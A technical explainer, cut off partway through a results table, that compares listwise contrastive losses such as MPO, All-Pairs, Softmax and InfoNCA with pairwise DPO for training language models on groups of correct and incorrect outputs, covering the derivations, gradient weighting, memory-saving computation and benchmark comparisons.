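# Listwise contrastive training versus pairwise preference training on successful and failed model outputs

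## What are the two kinds of training, and what do they learn from?

Preference training methods adjust a language model using several outputs for the same task, some better than others. They are part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Preference training began as a way to capture human tastes in style and helpfulness, and developers now also use it for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

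The standard method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO's loss (the number that training minimizes) is pairwise because it compares one good output with one bad output. A listwise loss compares a larger group of good and bad outputs at once. Both are contrastive in Lambert's sense, because the loss is computed by comparing examples with each other rather than for each example separately.

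### Outputs, probabilities and labels

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and the right answer is 12. Three solutions reach 12, two by algebra and one by listing the cases. Of the other five, three contain the same sign error, one fails to apply a condition in the question, and one stops before reaching an answer. These eight outputs form a group with three successes and five failures.

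A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The probability of a solution several hundred tokens long is extremely small, so programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

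The labels come from outside the model. For maths, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a tool that accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also list unit tests for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics. When there is no single right answer, developers use a reward model, a separate network that gives each output a numerical score, or ask another language model to judge the outputs. Any of these methods can err. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer will pass a solution that reaches the right answer by luck.

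### Why imitation is not enough

The simplest way to use the group is to keep the three successes and train the model to reproduce them, a method known as rejection fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues object that the model learns nothing from low-scoring outputs, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also calls the filtering wasteful. In the example, the sign error appeared in three of the eight attempts but has no direct influence on training. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the three successes lowers the probability of all other outputs, whether they contain the sign error or use a fourth correct method.

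Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. They updated one copy on correct attempts only and another on incorrect attempts only. The success-only copy got better at solving problems in a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the starting model when allowed more than eight attempts per problem. The failure-only copy matched or beat the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. Their explanation is that lowering the probability of a wrong token spreads the freed probability over the alternatives in proportion to what the model already gave them. This helps only if the model already has good alternatives, as this one did, so failures alone cannot teach the model a method it lacks.

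Contrast also beat imitation in *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two on the same pool of outputs. On Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the average over fifteen benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 52.2 with rejection fine-tuning and to 56.5 with DPO on one random pair per task. The DPO run also included a likelihood term, a loss that directly raises the probability of successes, so it combined imitation with contrast. The effect of contrast alone is less clear. In the paper's maths experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, rejection fine-tuning scored 43.1, DPO without the likelihood term 43.5, and DPO with it 45.7.

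### From a model of choice to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of how people choose between two items. Each item has a hidden strength r, and the stronger item usually wins but not always. For a success s and a failure f,

P(s beats f) = exp(r(s)) / [exp(r(s)) + exp(r(f))] = σ(r(s) − r(f)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

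Before DPO, developers fitted a reward model to human choices with this formula, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. A frozen copy of that starting model, the reference model, serves as the yardstick for drift. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution. Write p(y) for the probability of output y under the trained model, q(y) for its probability under the reference model, and β (beta) for the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model is then

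p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every output the model could conceivably write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z.

Z is the same for every output to a given task, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences in strength, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains of the reward is the score,

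u(y) = β · log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is positive when training has made an output likelier than it was under the reference model. Putting scores in place of strengths, and taking minus the logarithm of the probability that the success wins, yields the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(u(s) − u(f)).

The difference u(s) − u(f) is the margin. The derivation removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, leaving a problem that resembles ordinary classification.

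The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, is

∇L = −β · σ(u(f) − u(s)) · [∇log p(s) − ∇log p(f)].

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen output s and lowers that of the rejected output f. The factor σ(u(f) − u(s)) scales the update. It is close to zero when u(s) is much higher than u(f), and approaches one as u(f) rises above u(s). Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

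For example, the reference model might give the success a log-probability of −42 and the failure −38. Beta is set to 0.5, the value in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese and English models.

| Situation | log p(s) | log p(f) | u(s) | u(f) | Margin | Loss | Push factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
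| Scores in the right order | −41 | −39 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Scores in the wrong order | −43 | −37 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The push is 2.7 times as strong when the scores are in the wrong order as when they are in the right order. In the middle row, the scores are in the right order and the loss has more than halved, but the failure is still about seven times as likely as the success, down from about 55 times. DPO measures change relative to the reference model, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model produces the success more often than the failure.

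Bradley-Terry also suits a maths checker less well than it suits human judges. People are inconsistent, so a finite margin can describe their choices. A checker ranks the correct answer higher every time, which corresponds to an infinite margin, and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Gao and colleagues report a related criticism by Azar and colleagues, whose alternative to DPO limits the margin to reduce overfitting.

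### Cutting a group down to one pair

The three successes and five failures in the running example make fifteen possible pairs, but DPO as usually practised uses only one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a typical method. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses, had another language model score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the highest with the lowest. They kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than a factor of 1.5. Including safety prompts, which used a separate scale, this left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models. Each pair left two of the four responses unused, except where a tie supplied a second rejected response.

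Maths answers are either correct or incorrect, with no ranking within each group, so Lanchantin and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random for each problem. They skipped problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which removed roughly half the maths problems from each batch. A listwise loss would not be able to use those problems either, because all the attempts at each one had the same result.

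Training on a single pair leaves out six of the eight outputs in the example. If the rejected output is the unfinished solution, the update does nothing specific about the sign error, which is the most common failure. Drawing a new random pair on each pass would eventually include the sign error, given enough passes. Pairing the best output with the worst selects the same two every time, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can harm results. When the number of responses sampled per prompt increased from the usual five or so towards 200, results from best-against-worst pairs stagnated or declined. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the average reward, instead of the worst one, worked better. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, about 3 points above the usual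 method. The best-against-worst pairs had produced the lowest training loss, which suggests that the two responses were too easy to tell apart.

Training can also suffer when the rejected response is too good. In the same experiments, pairing a very good response with an above-average one lowered the win rate to 34.6%. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn more from near-miss failures than from random wrong answers. The two findings need not conflict, because a near miss in maths is still wrong, whereas Xiao and colleagues' above-average response may have had little wrong with it.

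### Keeping the whole group

Listwise training puts all eight outputs into one loss instead of choosing a pair. The loss falls as the successes' scores rise relative to the failures', and how much training raises or lowers each output's score depends on the scores of others in the group. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) derives such a loss by extending the Bradley-Terry model from comparing two items to comparing two sets. DPO is the special case with one output in each set. The basic version needs no ranking within either set, which suits a checker that reports only right or wrong. Other listwise losses do use a full ranking or numerical rewards. The drawback is that, as Leng and colleagues point out, a straightforward implementation has to keep the whole group in memory until the update is complete.

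### Fixed and fresh outputs

Either loss can be used for offline or online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs collected and labelled beforehand. In online training, the current model generates new outputs, a checker or reward model labels them, the model is updated, and the cycle repeats. DPO began as an offline method, but Gao and colleagues stress that the choice between offline and online training is independent of the algorithm.

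Whether training is offline or online can matter more than the choice of method. Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.4% on the Math500 benchmark. Offline DPO raised the score to 53.7% and online DPO to 58.7%. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an online method that weights each output by how its reward compares with its group's average, reached 58.1%. Refreshing the generating model only once every 100 updates gave 58.9%, so the outputs don't have to come from the latest version of the model. The standard errors are above one point, so the last three results are indistinguishable. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that DPO in repeated rounds of sampling and training consistently beats offline DPO. If an experiment compares offline training on pairs with online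 training on groups, we therefore can't tell which of the two differences produced the result.

A plausible reason for the gap is that once a model has stopped making the sign error, training on a fixed dataset still penalises that error and provides no examples of whatever error has replaced it. Offline outputs may also come from other models. Leng and colleagues collected theirs from sixteen models, so some of the failures may be ones the trained model would rarely have produced.

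### Three meanings of temperature

Beta scales the score, which determines how much a given change in probability affects the loss. Gupta and colleagues call it an inverse temperature in their text but "temperature" in their algorithm. The target temperature is used in losses that train the model towards a desired distribution over the group, such as InfoNCA, and controls how strongly that distribution favours the highest-scoring outputs. The sampling temperature sets the randomness of generation (1.0 for LLM-jp-4, 0.8 for Xiao and colleagues). It does not appear in the loss, but it affects which successes and failures are available to compare.

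## How does a listwise loss treat a group of successes and failures?

Losses called "listwise" need different kinds of label. Some need the whole group ranked from best to worst. InfoNCA and similar losses need a numerical reward for each output, and these rewards set a target distribution for the model to match. Others need only the split into successes and failures. All of these losses use DPO's score, u(y), but they combine the scores of a group differently. This determines which failures training pushes down hardest and whether it ever stops pushing them down.

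### Ranking the whole group

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from two items to a full ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: someone picks the best output from the whole group, then the best of those left, and so on to the end. At each step, an output's chance of selection is proportional to exp(u). For outputs ranked y₁, y₂, …, y_K,

P(ranking) = product over k of exp(u(y_k)) / [exp(u(y_k)) + exp(u(y_k+1)) + … + exp(u(y_K))],

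and the loss is −log P. Suppose three outputs have scores of 1, 0 and −1, in ranked order. The first choice then has probability 0.67, the second has 0.73 and the last is certain, so the ranking has probability 0.49. With two outputs there is only one real choice, and the formula turns back into Bradley-Terry.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this extension of DPO in an appendix, where the constant Z cancels as it does for pairs. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) describes PRO, a method that trains on responses that people have ranked. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed that both methods reduce to the same loss, which was already known in document ranking as list MLE. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies this loss to ranked chains of video captions.

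A full ranking is a poor fit for right-or-wrong labels. In the running example of three successes and five failures, 720 different rankings are consistent with the checker's labels, and the developer would have to pick one arbitrarily. All scores are zero at the start of training, and differentiating the loss there shows that the first update raises the top five outputs in the ranking and lowers only the bottom three. The update therefore raises the two failures that the developer happened to rank fourth and fifth, because the loss uses only the order of the outputs and not where the successes end.

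Liu and colleagues make a related objection about ties, which are common in ranking data. They also point out that the loss ignores how far apart the labels are, so three responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 get the same treatment as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their own method, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO loss over every pair with different labels and multiplies each pair's loss by

|G(i) − G(j)| · |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|.

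Here G = 2^label − 1 measures how good an output is, and D = log(1 + rank) depends on its place in the model's current ranking by score. In the experiments, a reward model compared eight responses with one another, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. Although the method belongs to the ranking literature, it doesn't need a full ranking by quality, because the formula also accepts labels of 1 and 0. Pairs with equal labels then contribute nothing, the first factor equals 1 for every remaining pair, and the second factor gives more weight to pairs that include a highly ranked output. For example, a pair at ranks 1 and 8 counts 38 times as much as a pair at ranks 7 and 8.

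### Matching a target distribution

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, introduced InfoNCA for data with numerical rewards, such as ratings from 0 to 10. Write r(y) for the reward and α for the target temperature. Each output has a target share and a model share of the group:

t(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / (sum of exp(r/α) over the group),

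m(y) = exp(u(y)) / (sum of exp(u) over the group).

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target shares t(y) and the model shares m(y), L = −(sum of t(y) · log m(y)). It is lowest when the model shares equal the target shares.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a classification problem. One output in a group comes from the ideal model p*, the rest come from the reference model q, and the task is to identify the one from p*. Here p* is the optimal model from DPO's derivation, with α in place of β. The correct probability for each output is p*(y)/q(y) divided by the sum of these ratios over the group, so Z cancels. They train the language model so that its own ratios give the same probabilities. In practice, the outputs come from a fixed dataset, and the rewards replace the unknown p*. A larger group gives a better estimate of Z, which makes the loss less biased.

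DPO is the limiting case with two outputs and α approaching zero, where the better output has a target share of one. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes pairwise training as a listwise loss whose target gives the entire share to one output. The paper's target is a weighted mixture of several distributions, one for each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. An output that is helpful but not quite honest can then have a middling target share, which a single chosen-or-rejected label can't express.

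### Four losses for a plain split

Leng and colleagues compared four losses that need only the split between successes and failures. Here, S is the sum of exp(u) over the successes, and F is the same sum over the failures.

Margin compares the average scores of the two sides:

L = −log σ(mean u(s) − mean u(f)).

All-Pairs computes the DPO loss for every success-failure pair, fifteen in the running example, and takes the average:

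L = mean over all pairs of −log σ(u(s) − u(f)).

Softmax compares each success with all the failures together:

L = mean over successes of −log σ(u(s) − log F).

The term log F, a log-sum-exp, behaves like a smoothed maximum. It is never lower than the highest failure score, and with five failures it exceeds that score by at most log 5, or about 1.6. This loss comes from *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024), which calls it S-DPO. In S-DPO, the single success is an item the user chose, and the failures are sampled from items the user had not interacted with, as *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) explains. Leng and colleagues extended the loss to several successes by averaging.

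MPO, the basic loss from *Multi-Preference Optimization*, looks at the successes' combined share of the group:

L = −log [S / (S + F)].

Gupta and colleagues justify the loss by imagining drawing one output from the group with probability proportional to exp(u). S/(S + F) is then the probability of drawing a success. If that probability is 80%, the loss is 0.22, regardless of how the 80% is divided among the successes.

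All four losses become DPO when the group has one success and one failure. The averages in Margin are then the two scores, All-Pairs has a single pair, and log F in Softmax equals u(f). The MPO fraction becomes exp(u(s)) / [exp(u(s)) + exp(u(f))], which is σ(u(s) − u(f)).

Softmax and MPO are also identical when there is one success and any number of failures, because σ(u(s) − log F) equals exp(u(s)) / [exp(u(s)) + F]. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, derives the same expression from the Plackett-Luce series of choices. It keeps only the first choice, in which the success is chosen over all the failures, and leaves the failures unranked.

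The two losses differ when a group has several successes. For example, if three successes score 5, 0 and 0 and five failures all score 0, MPO's loss is only 0.03, because the first success accounts for nearly all of the total. Softmax's loss is 1.21, because two of the three successes score the same as the failures.

When every score is zero, the loss is 0.69 for Margin and All-Pairs, 0.98 for MPO and 1.79 for Softmax. Comparing values from different losses therefore doesn't show which model is better.

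### How each loss weights the failures

An output's gradient coefficient is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output's score, and how strongly training pushes on the output depends on it. The update raises the score when the coefficient is negative and lowers it when the coefficient is positive. Leng and colleagues give the coefficients for successes, and those for failures follow by differentiating the same formulas. In the table below, n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures.

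| Loss | Coefficient of a success s | Coefficient of a failure f |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −σ(u(f) − u(s)) | σ(u(f) − u(s)) |
| Margin | −σ(mean u(f) − mean u(s)) / n_s | σ(mean u(f) − mean u(s)) / n_f |
| All-Pairs | −(mean over failures of σ(u(f) − u(s))) / n_s | (mean over successes of σ(u(f) − u(s))) / n_f |
| Softmax | −[F / (exp(u(s)) + F)] / n_s | mean over successes of exp(u(f)) / (exp(u(s)) + F) |
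| MPO | −[exp(u(s)) / S] · [F / (S + F)] | exp(u(f)) / (S + F) |

In each loss, successes have negative coefficients, failures have positive ones, and the coefficients sum to zero across the group. The total upward push on the successes therefore equals the total downward push on the failures. For the same reason, adding a constant to every score leaves each loss unchanged. The losses depend only on differences between scores, so reducing a loss does not guarantee that a success becomes more likely.

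Numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose that partway through training the three successes all score 0 and the five failures score between 2 and −2. The coefficients of the failures are then:

| Failure | Score | Margin | All-Pairs | Softmax | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error, first solution | 2 | 0.100 | 0.176 | 0.586 | 0.506 |
| Sign error, second solution | 1 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.216 | 0.186 |
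| Sign error, third solution | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Missed condition | −1 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Unfinished solution | −2 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Total | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.795 |

Margin pushes equally on all five failures, including the two that already score well below the successes. All-Pairs weights each failure by its average violation, which measures how far it is from scoring safely below the successes. The worst failure gets about seven times the push of the mildest, but no failure can get more than 1/n_f (0.2 here), however high its score.

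In both Softmax and MPO, the highest-scoring failure receives 64% of the total push. Leng and colleagues describe this in Softmax as a smooth form of hard-negative mining, which means training mainly on the wrong examples that are hardest for a model to reject. The two columns match because a failure's coefficient is proportional to exp(u(f)) in both losses, so they always divide the push among the failures in the same proportions. The losses differ in the size of the total push and in how they divide the upward push among the successes.

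A "hard" failure in this sense is one that has become more likely relative to the reference model, which is not necessarily the failure the model produces most often. At the start of training every score is zero, so all four losses treat a very common error and a very rare one alike. Repetition within the group, however, matters from the start. The sign error appears in three of the five failures, so it receives three fifths of the initial downward push, whereas a single random pair would miss it two times in five.

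The number of failures also affects how hard some of the losses push. At the start, the total push in Margin and All-Pairs is 0.5 whatever the group size. In MPO it is the fraction of outputs that failed, which is 0.625 in the example, and in Softmax it is n_f / (1 + n_f), or 0.83. The split between successes and failures varies from task to task in online training, so MPO and Softmax push harder on tasks where most attempts fail.

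Gupta and colleagues also offer a weighted version of MPO for numerical rewards. It splits the group at the mean reward and adds a bonus to each output's score, proportional to the distance between its reward and the mean. Among failures with equal scores before the bonus, the one with the lowest reward then gets the strongest push. This works only if the bonus uses the absolute distance, as it does in the paper's main text and code. An appendix uses a signed distance instead, which would weaken the push on the worst failures.

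### Where each loss comes to rest

Under MPO, a failure's coefficient equals its share of the group, exp(u(f))/(S + F). This is positive as long as the failure has any probability, so the downward push shrinks but never reaches zero. The successes' scores have a ceiling because no probability can exceed one. For a success with a log-probability of −42 under the reference model and β = 0.5, the ceiling is 21. The loss can therefore approach zero only if the failures' scores fall without limit, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the failures' probabilities tend towards zero.

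No finite scores minimize All-Pairs or Softmax either, and these losses also can approach zero only if every failure falls far below the successes. Margin's condition is weaker because it depends only on average scores. Suppose that the successes score 0, four failures have fallen to −10 and the fifth has risen to 3. Margin's loss is only 0.0006, although one failure outscores every success. The loss is 0.61 for All-Pairs, 2.04 for MPO and 3.05 for Softmax. Margin can therefore be close to zero when most failures are easy to suppress, even if one is not and still scores too high. Leng and colleagues found only small differences between the four losses on benchmarks, but benchmark averages would not reveal whether one particular error had survived.

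InfoNCA's gradient coefficient is m(y) − t(y), the model share minus the target share, so training stops when the two shares are equal for every output. Chen and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the difference between two outputs' scores ends up equal to the difference between their rewards divided by α.

Suppose the checker's labels serve as rewards of 1 and 0, with α = 1. Each of the five failures then has a target share of 7.6%, for a total of 38%. Once a failure's share drops below 7.6%, the coefficient changes sign and training raises the failure again. With the scores in the table above, InfoNCA would push down the two highest-scoring sign errors and raise the other three failures, which MPO would keep lowering.

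At this minimum of the loss, each success scores 1 higher than each failure. In the earlier DPO example, a margin of 1 still left the failure about seven times as likely as the success. Lowering α widens the score gap, and at α = 0.1 the five failures together have a target share of less than 0.01%.

The same arithmetic can raise a mediocre answer's share from the start. Take four answers rated 8, 6, 1 and 1, and set α to 3.3, the highest value Chen and colleagues tried. The target shares are 56%, 31%, 7% and 7%. Every model share starts at 25%, so training raises the shares of the answers rated 8 and 6. A developer who accepted only the 8 would label the 6 a failure, and MPO would then push it down.

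The problem can take a different form without a reference model. *REFA* (2024) analyses InfoNCA in this setting and finds that it can promote low-quality responses and generate contradictory signals. Judging by the gradient, this may happen because there is no reference model to even out the starting scores. A poor answer that the model hardly ever writes then starts with a share near zero, which is below its target, so training makes the answer more common.

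Gupta and colleagues call InfoNCA's stationary point suboptimal because it sets the change from the reference model, when it might be better to set the output probabilities directly. But Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, since their ideal model is the reference model adjusted by the rewards and so keeps some of the reference model's preferences. That makes sense for helpfulness ratings, where a 6 is a little worse than an 8 and the rating may be noisy. There is less reason to do this when a reliable checker has found a solution to be wrong, because there is no obvious reason to preserve any of that solution's probability.

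Target matching can still push the failures' shares towards zero. One of the losses that Liu and colleagues tested sets each output's target share to its label divided by the sum of the labels. With labels of 1 for successes and 0 for failures, each of the three successes has a target of one third and each failure has a target of zero, so the failures' shares shrink as they do under MPO. The remaining difference is that this loss requires equal scores for the three successes, whereas MPO accepts any division among them.

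Real training usually ends long before a loss reaches its limit. Gupta et al. and Leng et al. both trained offline for one pass through the data. So these results mainly describe the direction in which a loss keeps pushing, and how a failure's coefficient changes as its score falls.

### Computing a joint loss one output at a time

To calculate a gradient, a program runs the model forward over an output, stores the intermediate results, called activations, and then works backwards through them. If each output had its own loss, the program could finish one output and free the memory before starting the next. In a joint loss, the coefficient of each output depends on the scores of the other seven, so a straightforward implementation runs all eight forward and keeps all their activations until the backward pass. Activation memory grows in proportion to the size of the group, and with responses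 of up to 8,192 tokens it can exceed a processor's memory.

All-Pairs can avoid this by treating every pair as a separate training example. This keeps memory use low, but the program processes the same outputs many times. A balanced group of 16 outputs contains 64 success-failure pairs, so it requires 128 passes over individual outputs instead of 16.

Leng and colleagues avoid both costs with a two-pass method based on the chain rule. The gradient of any of these losses is

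∇L = sum over outputs of c(y) · ∇u(y),

where c(y) is the gradient coefficient from the table of formulas. The coefficients need only the scores, which are single numbers. In the first pass, the program computes every score without storing activations, and from the scores it works out the coefficients. In the second pass, it treats the coefficients as fixed and uses the simpler loss

L' = sum over outputs of c(y) · u(y).

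This is a sum, so the program can process the outputs one by one and add up their gradients. With MPO and the scores in the earlier example, it would process the first sign error with a coefficient of 0.506, free the memory, process the second with 0.186, and so on. The value of L' has no meaning of its own, but its gradient at the current parameters equals that of the original loss. The program must recompute the coefficients after each update.

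The method requires an extra forward pass for every output. In tests on a single 80 GB processor, Leng and colleagues found that memory use stayed almost constant as groups grew, while time per step increased modestly. The straightforward implementation often ran out of memory on larger groups or longer sequences, and the pair-by-pair version was much slower. Computing time still limits the group size, so they used groups of 16 for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters but only 8 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The method also suits only optimisers that use just the gradient, such as the widely used AdamW, because L' does not reproduce the curvature of the original loss.

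The two-pass gradient is mathematically equal to the straightforward one, but rounding can make the computed values differ. Leng and colleagues compared the two on a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, using random tokens and 16-bit arithmetic. At the first step, the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was mostly above 0.98. The lowest value was 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. This is larger than one might expect for two calculations of the same quantity, but it is probably numerical noise, because the similarity for All-Pairs ranged from 0.960 to 0.996 across optimisers and learning rates, which cannot affect the first gradient. The discrepancy also did not grow steadily with group size, and the two sets of parameters remained very close after ten updates.

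## Do groups beat single pairs when the rest is held equal?

A fair comparison uses the same tasks, outputs, labels and starting model for both kinds of training, and changes only how many outputs enter each loss. Leng and colleagues come closest to this, in both offline and online tests. Two older papers, one by Gupta and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, used smaller groups and got partly different results.

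### Offline training on three models

Leng and colleagues took prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from the Olmo project, and scored several models' responses to each prompt with a reward model. For each prompt, they counted the eight highest-scoring responses as successes and the eight lowest as failures. They dropped prompts where the two sets' scores overlapped at the boundary, then discarded the scores. The group losses trained on all 16 responses, while DPO trained on one success and one failure drawn at random from the same 16. For the largest model, the groups had four successes and four failures.

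All runs used the same learning rate, lasted 1,139 updates and included a likelihood term. The two smaller models were trained with beta at 2, 5, 10 and 15, and the largest only at 2. These values are high because the loss divides each output's log-probability by the output's length, which gives much smaller numbers. The table gives average benchmark scores at each method's best setting.

| Model and tests | DPO | Margin | All-Pairs | Softmax | MPO |
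|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, all tests | 32.8 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Maths only | 21.4 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Other tests | 37.8 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, all tests | 48.5 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Maths only | 46.5 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.0 |
| Other tests | 49.8 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, all tests | 56.5 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
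| Maths only | 52.8 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Other tests | 59.0 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 |

All four group losses beat DPO on both Olmo models, by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the smaller and 1.0 to 3.1 on the larger. On Gemma, Softmax tied with DPO and the other three did slightly worse. The paper's claim that groups "consistently" outperform single pairs is therefore too strong.

Even the tie on Gemma depended on stopping early. Softmax averaged 32.8 at update 200 but had fallen to 28.2 by the end of the same run. At the final checkpoints, the best group result on Gemma at any beta is MPO's 31.9, while DPO still scores 32.8. On the Olmo models, the group losses keep their lead at the final checkpoint.

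Most of the gain was in maths. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the six maths tests accounted for about nine tenths of All-Pairs' lead over DPO. AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, accounted for about a third of the lead by itself. Outside maths, All-Pairs was half a point ahead of DPO, and the other three group losses were behind DPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, about a third of All-Pairs' lead came from other subjects. But on HumanEval+, a coding test, all four group losses scored below DPO on both Olmo models.

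The choice of checkpoint may have added to the emphasis on maths. Leng and colleagues tested each model on maths every 100 updates, compared the best-scoring checkpoint with the last one, and reported the better of the two. For the smaller models they also reported the result from the best beta, so each figure in the table is the highest of up to eight results. They treated every method in the table the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour groups, but it makes differences of a point or less hard to interpret, especially as the tables have no error bars.

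The group losses perform similarly, and their ranking changes between models. All-Pairs ranked first on both Olmo models and last on Gemma. How a loss weights the failures relative to each other has no consistent effect on the average results.

### A better choice of pair

A random pair is a fairly weak baseline because it might consist of the eighth- and ninth-best responses by reward in a group of 16, which could be almost equally good. Leng and colleagues also tried pairing the best response with the worst, but only with beta at 2, so the next table gives every method's result at that value, taking the better of the two checkpoints.

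| Model | DPO, random pair | DPO, best against worst | Margin | All-Pairs | Softmax | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 |

On the Olmo models, training DPO on best-against-worst pairs closes more than half of the gap between DPO and All-Pairs. It also puts DPO ahead of Margin on both Olmo models and level with Softmax on the larger one. On Gemma, only Margin does better than DPO with these pairs. Leng and colleagues say that the gap shrinks but their conclusion stands. This holds for All-Pairs and MPO on the Olmo models, but not for group losses in general.

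However, choosing the best-against-worst pair requires the reward scores, whereas the group losses use only labels showing which eight responses are successes. A checker that reports only right or wrong doesn't rank the responses, so a random pair is the natural baseline. Even when responses are ranked, the best against the worst may not be the strongest pair, as Xiao and colleagues found when they sampled many more responses per prompt.

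### Online training on maths problems

In Leng and colleagues' online experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model made eight attempts at each problem, and a program labeled each attempt right or wrong by checking its final answer. The group losses used all eight attempts, whatever the mix of successes and failures, while DPO used one random pair. Beta was 5 throughout.

With the likelihood term, DPO averaged 45.7 on six maths tests. All-Pairs averaged 46.6, Softmax 47.3, and Margin and MPO both 47.6. These four methods beat DPO by 0.9 to 1.9 points, a smaller lead than on the Olmo models.

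Leng and colleagues tested the model every five steps of a 100-step run and reported the highest result. Each score is thus the best of about 20 noisy measurements, which tends to be too high. AMC23, a test with 40 questions, contributes more to each group loss's lead than any other test. On the 500-question MATH500, Softmax beat DPO by four questions, and the other three group losses scored lower than DPO.

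The methods also differ in their likelihood term, which trains the model to imitate several correct solutions under a group loss but only one under DPO. This difference can't explain the whole online lead, because all four group losses also beat DPO without the term.

Lanchantin and colleagues found no such advantage in their online experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DPO on one random pair did as well as GRPO on the full group. The two results don't contradict each other, because GRPO differs from these losses in other ways. But they suggest that training on one random pair loses little when the model keeps generating new attempts.

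### Why did training on all pairs fail in an older experiment?

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that how groups were formed could matter more than their size. They trained two base models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses from various models. GPT-4 rated the responses from 0 to 10. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

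| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
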